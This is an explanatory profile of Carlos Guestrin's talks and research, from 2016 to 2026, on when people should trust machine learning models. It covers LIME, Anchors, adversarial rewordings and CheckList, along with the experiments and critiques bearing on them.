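# Carlos Guestrin on when people should trust AI: talks and interviews, 2016–2026

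## Who Carlos Guestrin is and what LIME does

Carlos Guestrin is a professor of computer science at Stanford University who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Since 2016 he has repeatedly discussed in talks and interviews when people have good reason to act on the output of such programs. His main technical contribution to this question is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that shows which parts of an input contributed to a model's output. Guestrin developed it at the University of Washington with his doctoral student Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Sameer Singh, then a postdoctoral researcher there.

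Guestrin earned his doctorate at Stanford and later taught at Carnegie Mellon University. There he started GraphLab, an open-source machine learning project, in 2009, according to Class Central's *Apple Acquires Coursera Professor's Startup for $200M*. He joined the University of Washington in 2012 and launched a company around the project in 2013. The company, called GraphLab, then Dato, then Turi, made a platform for developers to build machine learning applications. Apple bought it in August 2016, reportedly for $200 million. Guestrin became Apple's senior director of machine learning and AI and, as GeekWire reported in 2018, kept his post at the University of Washington. He has since moved to Stanford, where he became director of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in February 2025. The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford's most influential AI figures of 2025* (2026) also lists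 him as a chief scientist at Virtue AI, an AI security company.

In the first half of 2016, Guestrin was running a company that sold tools for checking models while publishing academic work on why models need checking, which affects how to read his early remarks. His abstract for an industry conference talk, *How Can We Trust Machine Learning?* (Guestrin, 2016), covers both the university's research on explanations and Dato's new products for evaluating and explaining models. The talk was partly a sales talk, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

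### The public record

Guestrin has made the argument mostly aloud, and what survives differs a good deal from one occasion to the next.

- 20 May 2016: a talk at the Seattle meeting of MLconf, the industry conference just mentioned. The abstract survives, and so does a recording of 23 minutes.
- 9 October 2016: an interview with Sam Charrington, mainly about LIME. The audio survives, and TWIML's *Explaining the Predictions of Machine Learning Models with Carlos Guestrin* gives a short summary.
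- 10 December 2016: an invited talk at a workshop of NIPS, a large machine learning conference, in Barcelona. The abstract survives in NIPS's *Invited Speakers' Abstracts* (2016). Much of it repeats the abstract of the joint LIME paper almost word for word, so it adds little as separate evidence of Guestrin's views.
- 27 June 2018: a talk at the GeekWire Cloud Tech Summit near Seattle, about the data that developers feed into their models. GeekWire published a report with direct quotations and a video of the whole talk.
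- 22 February 2022: a 28-minute podcast interview with the Stanford professor Russ Altman, The Future of Everything's *Why AI must embody the values of its users* (2022). The audio survives. The programme reissued it in April 2024 with a list of chapters.
- 9 March 2022: an online seminar for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in which Guestrin set out three conditions for trust. The abstract is in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Carlos Ernesto Guestrin* (2022). There are two recordings of talks under this title, one of 59 minutes and one of 52, and Wladawsky-Berger (2022), who attended the seminar, wrote an account of it.
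- 2022: a lecture on explaining models for CS229, Stanford's machine learning course. The slides survive.
- 20 February 2025: a printed interview, Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), with one answer on how far people can rely on a chatbot outside their own field.

The Data Wranglers' undated podcast *Machine Learning with Carlos Guestrin* comes from sometime after Guestrin's years at Apple. Its show notes mention Face ID, shifts in data and the "unknown unknowns" that worried him there.

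Recordings and printed answers carry more weight than abstracts because they give Guestrin's own words, while an abstract gives only the plan of a talk. The technical papers are a separate case because three people wrote them without marking who wrote which sentence.

### What the 2016 paper means by trust

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the LIME paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) start from the premise that people who do not trust a model or a prediction will not use it. They offer no experiment to test this premise, but they cite earlier findings that explanations made people more willing to accept movie recommendations. Those findings do not show whether the recommendations deserved to be accepted.

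The paper then distinguishes trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on one output of a model, from trusting the model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A doctor looking at a single diagnosis has to decide whether to trust the prediction, while a hospital choosing whether to install the system has to decide whether to trust the model. The doctor might accept one diagnosis because the reasons behind it are sound and still not want the system running unattended.

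Both decisions are hard when the model is a black box, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Neural networks are black boxes, and so is a random forest that combines the votes of a thousand decision trees. Developers usually rely instead on held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on data they set aside from training. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient, for several reasons.

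The first is leakage. The training data and the held-out data often come from the same collection, so a flaw in the collection appears in both. The paper cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that exploited the number would score well on the held-out patients without learning anything about disease. A related problem is dataset shift, in which the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on, so the old score no longer applies. The score may also measure the wrong thing. A recommender that favours clickbait can predict clicks more accurately and still drive readers away over time.

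In each case, the reasons behind a prediction could reveal a problem that the accuracy score does not show. A patient ID is hard to miss at the top of a list of reasons for a diagnosis. The paper demonstrates this with a text classifier that relied on e-mail headers and an image classifier that relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues propose using explanations alongside accuracy scores.

### How LIME produces an explanation

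The paper defines an explanation as words or images that show how parts of the input relate to the output. Its opening example is a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge about flu.

LIME gets such a list without looking inside the model. It relies on the observation that a complex model often behaves simply close to one particular input, even if the overall pattern of its outputs is far too complicated for a simple formula. Guestrin (2022) breaks the procedure into five steps in *AI Ethics*, the lecture slides for CS229.

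1. Perturb the input. LIME describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, which for text are the words and for an image are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many altered copies by removing parts at random, deleting some words or greying out some patches.
2. Query the model. Every altered copy goes through the black box, and LIME records the probability that comes out.
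3. Weight the samples by closeness. A copy that has lost one word counts for more than a copy that has lost most of them.
4. Fit a sparse linear model to the weighted samples. "Linear" means that each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and "sparse" means that only a few parts have an amount other than zero.
5. Read off the weights. A positive weight marks a part that pushed the model towards the output, and a negative weight marks a part that pushed against it.

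In the paper's notation, the explanation ξ(x) of an input x is the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), taken over all g in G

- f is the black box. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability that x belongs to the class in question.
- G is the family of simple models that could serve as explanations, and g is one member of it. The paper uses linear models, though decision trees or short lists of rules would also fit the definition.
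- π_x measures closeness to x. The paper sets π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where z is an altered copy, D is a distance and σ fixes how quickly a copy's influence fades as it gets further from x.
- L is the unfaithfulness of g to f near x. For each altered copy, take the difference between the two models' outputs, square it and multiply by π_x(z); L is the sum.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g. For linear models the paper makes it infinite as soon as g uses more than K parts, which acts as a hard cap on the length of the explanation.
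- argmin picks the g for which the total is smallest.

A longer explanation can follow the model more closely but is harder to read, so the formula balances these two aims. Finding the best set of K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates it. It chooses the K parts with Lasso, a standard method that shrinks the weights of unhelpful parts to zero, and then sets their weights with ordinary least squares. Explaining one prediction of a thousand-tree random forest from 5,000 altered copies took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network from Google, took about ten minutes.

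Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately designed LIME to treat every model as a black box, and they defended that choice in a companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). The alternative is to use only models that people can read directly, such as short rule lists. The three researchers object that such models are too weak for language, images and sound, and that a team which has built its explanations around one type of model finds it hard to switch to a better one. They concede that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, and that a readable model may be the better choice where it is just as accurate.

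### A worked example

Guestrin's slides use the sentence "This is a horrible movie." to show how LIME treats text. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is positive, and only the words "horrible" and "movie" matter. LIME runs the model on all four possible versions of the text. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Words kept | Model's probability of "positive" | Value from the linear fit |
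|---|---|---|
| "horrible" and "movie" | 0.10 | 0.1175 |
| "horrible" | 0.12 | 0.1025 |
| "movie" | 0.55 | 0.5325 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.5175 |

This example gives the four samples equal weight and includes an intercept in the linear model, a constant that represents the text with both words removed. (The paper's formula has no intercept, so the fit would have to assign that text a probability of zero.) Each word's weight is then the average probability with the word minus the average without it. That is 0.11 − 0.525 = −0.415 for "horrible" and 0.325 − 0.31 = +0.015 for "movie." The explanation attributes nearly all of the low score to "horrible," and the fit is within 0.0175 of the classifier's probability for every sample.

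The small weight is less trustworthy than the large one. In the actual review, deleting "movie" raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.12, so the word counts slightly against a positive verdict there. Its fitted weight has the opposite sign because it averages this effect with the effect of "movie" when "horrible" is absent. If the versions are weighted by their closeness to the original, with 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each one-word version and 0.1 for the empty version, the fitted weights become −0.436 for "horrible" and −0.006 for "movie". The weight for "horrible" is still strongly negative, but the one for "movie" has changed sign. Readers can rely on the long bars in a LIME explanation but have little reason to trust the short ones.

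### The limits the paper admits

Ribeiro and colleagues name two drawbacks of their method. One is that the chosen parts may not be able to express what the model is doing. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, a list of present and absent patches can't convey that, because the tint covers the whole picture.

The other is that a model may be far from linear even close to the input, in which case no faithful linear explanation may exist. The companion paper contains a mild case. A neural network correctly rates "This is not bad." as positive, and LIME gives positive weights to both "not" and "bad". Only the combination makes the sentence positive, but a linear model can't represent combinations, so it divides the weight between the two words. A reader who took the weights at face value would conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise. LIME can at least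 measure how well the simple model matches the black box on the altered copies, and the paper suggests showing users that figure.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any review, so the correct explanations were known. On two sets of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these models relied on. This is good evidence that LIME works when a model can be described briefly, but much weaker evidence that it works on large neural networks, for which nobody has a true list to compare against.

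### From one prediction to a whole model

Explaining a single prediction helps a person decide whether to trust that prediction, but deciding whether to deploy a model takes more. The paper therefore includes an extension, SP-LIME, which chooses a small set of explained predictions for a person to inspect. The person decides how many to inspect, say ten. SP-LIME gives each word an importance score that grows with its weights across all the explanations. It then picks examples one at a time, each time taking the one whose words not yet covered have the highest total importance. This greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with that number of examples.

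That guarantee concerns coverage of the words in the explanations, so it depends on faithful explanations and a sufficiently varied pool of examples. A fault that shows up only on inputs outside the pool will not appear in any of the ten. The method was built for text, and the companion paper leaves open how to choose examples for images or tables of numbers. SP-LIME does keep the amount of reading manageable, so that a person who knows the subject can judge whether a model's reasons make sense.

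## Two examples of accurate models that should not be trusted

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin based much of their argument for examining the reasons for a model's predictions on two examples, a classifier that relied on e-mail headers and another that relied on snow. Guestrin was still teaching with both examples in 2022.

### The argument about accuracy

In the 2016 MLconf abstract, Guestrin wrote that companies that want people to adopt their machine learning applications must first build trust in the models. Trust here meant confidence that a model achieves the desired outcome and a good understanding of how it makes predictions. The abstract also promoted Dato's tools, and a vendor of such tools gains when customers trust their models more. In both examples, though, the explanation gives people a reason to trust a model less.

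TWIML recorded its interview at two O'Reilly conferences in New York that autumn, after the sale to Apple. That year Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also wrote a popular article, *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, published by O'Reilly. It warns that accuracy on held-out data and similar scores "can be very misleading", partly because some mistakes are too embarrassing to accept, however rare.

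In his slides for the 2022 CS229 lecture, Guestrin asks when a model is ready to deploy and points out that it is hard to know whether a model works "for the right reasons". He then asks, "Isn't test accuracy enough?" He answers that test accuracy, another name for held-out accuracy, can miss bad data, biases and poor performance in critical cases. For instance, a diagnostic model could be right about 98% of patients and wrong about every patient with a rare disease, and those errors would barely lower its average accuracy.

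In a simulation in the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and held-out reviews, each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other, but in a further test set it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose held-out accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose accuracy on the further test set differed by at least 5. Nobody could have picked the better model from the held-out scores. A simulated user who distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations picked the better model more reliably with LIME than with a cruder explanation method. However, the simulated user recognised every artificial feature, so the result shows only that the explanations contained the necessary information, not that people would notice it.

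### Atheism and Christianity

The text example uses 20 Newsgroups, a long-used benchmark of posts from mid-1990s online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on header words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

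The model also relied on names. In the sample message on Guestrin's slides, a writer named Keith calls Christianity the one true religion. The name Keith appears in 11% of the training posts, always on the atheist side, so the model treats it as evidence of atheism.

The held-out posts had the same quirk. The O'Reilly article uses a random forest with 92.4% accuracy on the same task. There, the word "posting" appears in almost 20% of the held-out posts but only twice in those about Christianity.

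To test the classifier on new data, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class. They also trained a second version after removing many of the bad features by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on hand-cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion that applied to them. A team that chose by held-out accuracy would still have picked it.

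The lecture slides round the figure to 57% and describe the test data as "recent data", which is slightly imprecise because the new texts were web pages rather than newsgroup posts, so they differed in medium as well as age. The hand-cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points on them. Headers and names therefore explain only part of the original classifier's fall of nearly 37 points. The rest probably comes from the change of medium and bad features that the cleaning missed.

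### How non-experts repaired the classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues first asked whether ordinary people could tell which of these two classifiers was better. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six posts with explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. A hundred people took part in each version of the experiment. In joint slides from November 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 89% chose correctly.

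The next experiment is the main evidence for human-in-the-loop debugging, in which people inspect a model's explanations, find bad reasons and correct the data or features. It started from the worse classifier and ran for three rounds.

1. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted each worker's words and retrained, which gave ten classifiers.
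2. Five new workers did the same for each of the ten, which gave 50 classifiers.
3. Five more workers did the same for each of the 50, which gave 250.

The workers did not know that the web pages existed, but accuracy on those pages still rose over the rounds from 57.3%. The paper charts the gains but does not give a figure for each round. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three people working one after another could improve a classifier in just under 11 minutes. Workers removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the posts and 157 when the posts were chosen at random, and the SP-LIME classifiers ended up more accurate. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, and at least half of them picked 174 of the 200 words.

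This is good evidence that people without technical training can repair a model of this kind. It is weaker evidence of how much LIME contributed, because no group tried to clean the classifier without explanations, though Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection and missed its serious problems. The task was also easy, because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with God and deleting a word is simple. Workers would have had more trouble with a misleading word that sounded religious.

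Hand-cleaning made the classifier better on new pages but lowered its held-out accuracy, so a team that watched only that score could have thought the repair had made the classifier worse.

### Wolves and huskies

The second example is better known and much smaller. The slides describe it as a neural network trained to tell wolves from huskies. In the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues write that they trained a logistic regression on image features from Google's Inception network, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

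Guestrin and his coauthors deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice the problem. People who describe the experiment as a discovery about a working system are mistaken.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were wrong for two of them, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the model might be using.

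| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named snow only after seeing the explanations, which is hard to attribute to chance even in a group this small. The percentages are rough, though, since a 95% confidence interval around 3 of 27 runs from about 4% to 28%.

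The study's design limits the result more than the numbers do. There was no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from seeing them and being asked again. The students had also been trained to think about misleading correlations, and nearly half suspected the snow before they saw any explanations. Most importantly, the study included no good classifier, so an explanation that made people suspicious of every model would have scored just as well. The experiment shows that trained people can use LIME to find a planted fault, but not that explanations help people tell good models from bad ones. The newsgroup comparison is better evidence for that.

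### Do explanations help people trust correctly?

An explanation can also raise trust where it shouldn't. Inception labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar, and LIME showed that the network had relied on the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues say this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its top answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. That may be a fair judgement of the model, but the added trust is a warning sign for someone who has to act on the answer.

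People need to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, an ability that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls "appropriate reliance". People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Simply raising trust reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Ribeiro co-wrote, is the most direct test of LIME. Its studies had 1,626 participants and used three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Earlier studies had mostly used models much more accurate than the people they advised, so people would have done best by following the model blindly. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which the model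 and unaided people did about equally well. On the review tasks, the model was right 84% of the time, and some participants saw the words LIME rated most influential highlighted in the text.

On the beer reviews, people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence reached 89% accuracy, better than either the model or people working alone. People who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations gave no significant benefit on the other two tasks either.

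Explanations made people more accurate when the model was right but, on the beer reviews and law school questions, less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, when the model was wrong, people with explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious enough to make people wary. Highlights chosen by a human expert gave no significant improvement over the automatic ones.

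Recent experiments with other kinds of explanation have mostly found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode barely changed (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The overall score for appropriate reliance rose only because people accepted more of the correct advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people with explanation interfaces over-relied on the system more, and links this partly to their feeling that they understood it better and trusted it more.

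Some evidence supports Guestrin. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more also used its explanations somewhat more. But some participants treated logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the verdict was unreliable, which is what Guestrin hoped people would do when he co-wrote the LIME paper. Having the underlying evidence helped because participants could check whether the system had read it correctly.

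These studies test a different decision from the one in Guestrin's two examples. Bansal's participants accepted or rejected one answer at a time, like the doctor with a single diagnosis, while the newsgroup workers and the husky students judged a whole model, like the hospital. A systematic fault such as reliance on headers appears in many explanations and looks absurd. When a model misjudges a mixed review, the highlighted words still look sensible because the review does contain positive words. The newer results therefore seriously weaken the claim that people can tell from explanations when to trust a prediction, but they do much less to weaken the claim that explanations help people find faults in a model.

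### When the explanation itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the explanation describes the model accurately. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), which Singh co-wrote, showed that a dishonest developer can build a classifier that discriminates purely by race or gender and still gets innocent-looking explanations from LIME. A hospital or court therefore can't use LIME alone to establish that a model doesn't discriminate if the seller has something to hide.

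The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to the whole approach. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation may also reproduce the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with. A simple model based on race could then match many of the predictions and "explain" them by a feature the original never used.

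Rudin also uses a photograph of a husky as an example. Heat maps meant to show which parts of the photograph a network used were almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". A person who saw only the map for the correct label would have been reassured for no good reason.

Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly wherever the stakes are high, and finds that this loses little or no accuracy on data with meaningful columns. For example, American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 inputs, but three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well. Guestrin's 2022 slides present accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off, which Rudin calls a myth.

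Rudin has the stronger argument for parole or credit decisions. That argument is weaker for language and photographs, where Rudin concedes that deep learning brings large gains and that interpretability is much harder to define. The objection that explanations can be unfaithful is less serious when they are used to flag possible problems, which people can then check, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the web pages. Declaring a model safe because its explanations look sensible requires far more trust in the method.

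### Guestrin's own list of weaknesses

Guestrin ended the 2022 lecture with a slide of typical challenges for explanation methods. He wrote that explanations are too simplistic, unstable, not causal and not focused on the information the task requires.

The complaint about simplicity goes back to 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in their slides that linear explanations give a "general idea" but are not precise. These explanations do not show which parts of the input could change without changing the prediction. The three researchers later developed Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to determine the prediction. In an example from the lecture, if a person's education stops short of high school, the model predicts a salary of $50,000 or less with a probability above 95%, almost regardless of their other attributes.

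Bansal's results illustrate the point about the task. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know whether it is wrong, and a list of influential words doesn't show that. LIME's explanations can also be unstable. It works from a random sample of altered copies of the input, so the weights can change from one run to the next, especially the small ones.

The lack of causality is a problem for one use of explanations that Guestrin recommends in the same lecture. The slides describe a patient whom a model had flagged as at risk of an opioid overdose, and who could not find out why or correct bad data. Guestrin suggests that explanations could let such people fix the data or change their behaviour to get a different outcome. Explanations may well help with fixing the data, but a LIME weight describes how the model's output responds to altered inputs, not what would lower a patient's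 actual risk.

All four weaknesses concern the explanation. The slide doesn't mention Bansal and colleagues' finding from two years earlier that people can be persuaded by a reasonable-looking explanation of a wrong answer. The list ends in an ellipsis, so it may not be complete.

### A current parallel

Guestrin's point about accuracy still applies to newer models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

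The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only if a model answered every variant in a family of questions correctly on every try, their average fell to 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already failed, so these figures do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. But they do show that a model can score well on a single try and still be much less reliable for someone who needs it to work every time.

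Kelly and colleagues found this gap by asking the same things again in slightly different ways and scoring the results more strictly, without explaining any individual answers. That supports Guestrin's view that an accuracy score is not enough to decide whether to trust a model, but the remedy here was a harder test.

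## From explaining predictions to clarity, competence and alignment

In June 2018 Guestrin, then at Apple, gave a talk at the GeekWire Cloud Tech Summit that focused less on finding a model's faults than on one of their main causes, the training data. GeekWire quoted him telling developers, "The data that you use is not this abstract thing." The data shapes what users experience, and he wanted developers to think about how it reflects "the culture and values that we aspire to".

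Guestrin compared machine learning to early photography. In GeekWire's paraphrase, the developers of photographic chemicals and processes treated white people as the "perfect" image, so photographs of people with other skin tones came out badly. Machine learning developers could repeat the mistake, with far worse results than an over-exposed photo.

The film is a good comparison for one kind of fault. A manufacturer that tested its film only on portraits of white people would have found nothing wrong, just as the newsgroup classifier looked good when tested on posts from the flawed collection it was trained on. The remedy is also fairly clear, since the manufacturer can test the film on more kinds of faces.

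The comparison is less helpful with values. A model can learn something that people would reject even from data that covers everyone and records the world accurately. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) examines a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. One of its rules was to predict rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five priors whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues call the model unfair for bail decisions. More records of the same kind would probably not remove the pattern. Someone has to decide that a court shouldn't use race, because that judgment can't be derived from the data.

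In the talk, Guestrin also welcomed pre-trained models and cloud services, which let developers use AI without knowing how to build it. He gave Apple's Vision framework as an example. But his advice is harder to follow with these tools, because developers who use somebody else's model did not choose its training data and often can't inspect it.

### What kept Guestrin up at night

The Data Wranglers published their interview with Guestrin on 24 February 2022, after he had left Apple. They discussed dataset shift and the "unknown unknowns" about data, privacy and user experiences that had worried him at Apple.

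Some dataset shift is foreseeable. A team that builds face recognition, for example, can expect hats and glasses and collect pictures of them. An unknown unknown is a condition that nobody on the team has thought of, so the held-out data probably don't contain it. Explanations don't help much either, because someone first has to find an input that the model gets wrong.

### Three conditions for trust

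Two weeks later, in the seminar of 9 March 2022, Guestrin presented explanations as one of three things trust depends on, which the Stanford HAI abstract calls clarity, competence and alignment. Clarity means people can get explanations of a model's predictions, which LIME provides. Competence means developers evaluate and test a model as rigorously as they would a software product. Alignment means the model's behaviour matches "the values we want to reflect in the world".

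A model can meet one condition and fail another. Three short rules that anyone can read may still give wrong answers, and a rearrest model could be accurate and still use race in a way people find unacceptable. The abstract describes the framework as a way of "driving increased trust", but the experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that more trust is not always an improvement.

Guestrin gave a talk with the same title and framework on 11 May 2022 in CS521, a Stanford course of guest lectures. The abstract in Stanford University's *Speaker Schedule (2022)* adds that "(complex) human choices" drive how people define, develop and deploy these systems. The recommended reading is the LIME paper, a paper on software-style testing and an article about how colour film rendered dark skin. These seem to correspond to clarity, competence and alignment, in that order. If so, he used the photography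 example from 2018 to illustrate alignment in 2022.

In his account of the March seminar, Wladawsky-Berger wrote only about explanations and took his quotations from the 2016 paper. The papers Guestrin co-wrote are a better guide to what he meant by competence.

### The model that answered "banana"

A visual question answering model receives a picture and a question about it. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a model that answered "banana" to "What is the mustache made of?" It gave the same answer when asked what the ground or the bed was made of. For this picture, the word "What" was enough to produce "banana" about 95% of the time. The word "many" was enough to produce "2", whether the question concerned bananas, people or planes.

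They found this with an early version of Anchors, which keeps some words of the question, varies the rest and counts how often the answer stays the same:

precision(A) = share of altered questions z with f(z) = f(x)

Here x is the original question, f is the model, and A is the rule that every altered question must satisfy, such as "contains the word What". The search starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the word that raises precision most, until precision reaches a set level, here 95%.

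The 95% refers to questions that a simple language model produced, many of them odd ones that a person would not ask, such as "What is the man made of?" The 2018 version of the paper shows why this matters with a photograph of a dog. The question-answering model answered "dog" to both "What animal is featured in this picture?" and "What floor is featured in this picture?", but it correctly answered "white" to "What color is the wall?" The altered questions had all kept the original's grammatical structure, so the rule did not cover every question that starts with "What".

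Still, no reasonable model should identify the floor as a dog. The example also links clarity and competence, because a method for explaining predictions exposed a failure that a test could then measure.

### Rewording the question

Guestrin's other example from question answering uses ordinary questions. A model correctly answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but switched to "green" when the question used the British spelling "colour" or began with "Which color".

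Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, describe a way to find such failures automatically.

1. Translate a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces many possible paraphrases.
2. Score how well each paraphrase x′ keeps the meaning of the original x, using S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)). P(x′|x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′. Dividing by the probability of getting x itself back makes scores comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability thinly among them.
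3. Put the paraphrases to the model and keep those that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
4. Generalise them into replacement rules, such as "What" plus a noun becoming "Which" plus the same noun. Discard rules that keep the meaning less than 90% of the time, then pick a small set that breaks as many different answers as possible.
5. Have a person reject any remaining rule that changes the meaning.

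Four such rules together flipped more than 10% of the model's correct answers. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2%, which Ribeiro and colleagues attributed to an American bias in how the data were collected. This is a small example of what Guestrin warned about at the GeekWire summit, because the model works less well for people who spell differently from those who produced its data.

The fifth step turned out to be necessary. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to review 20 proposed rules for question answering, and on average they accepted fewer than nine. But the same people were much worse at finding bugs on their own. The rules they wrote flipped 3.0% of correct answers, compared with 14.2% for the machine-generated rules they accepted. Writing rules also took them 16.9 minutes, while reviewing took 10.1.

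Ribeiro and colleagues took the rules that at least 20 people had accepted, applied them to the training data, and retrained on the enlarged set to repair the models. They did the same for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Error rate on ordinary validation data | Correct answers flipped by the rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, original | 44.4% | 12.6% |
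| Question answering, retrained | 45.7% | 1.4% |
| Film reviews, original | 22.1% | 12.6% |
| Film reviews, retrained | 21.3% | 3.4% |

The repair clearly worked on the bugs it targeted, and the changes in error on ordinary inputs are no larger than retraining from a different random start would produce. However, the final test used the same rules as the retraining, so it doesn't show that the models can handle other rewordings. The question-answering model still got almost half of the ordinary questions wrong.

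### Testing models like software

Rewording finds one type of fault. Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh proposed a broader method, CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). It borrows behavioural testing from software engineering, where testers check what a program does with given inputs without looking at how it works inside.

A CheckList user fills in a grid. The rows are abilities that a language model should have, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events. The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in only one direction, if at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted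 sentiment more positive. The last two types can be run without knowing the correct answers, because they only compare the model's outputs with each other. Templates with blanks for verbs and nouns let a user produce hundreds of test sentences at once.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this in November 2019 on commercial services that rate how positive a text is. The table gives the share of test cases that each service failed.

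| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." and similar | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." and similar | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Swapping place names | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding an insult | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

These figures don't estimate how often customers got a wrong answer, because Ribeiro and colleagues selected tests with high failure rates. The results for BERT, a research model, are more direct evidence against relying on held-out accuracy. BERT was right on 91.5% of the held-out sentences containing a negation but failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end. Most negations in the held-out data were presumably easier.

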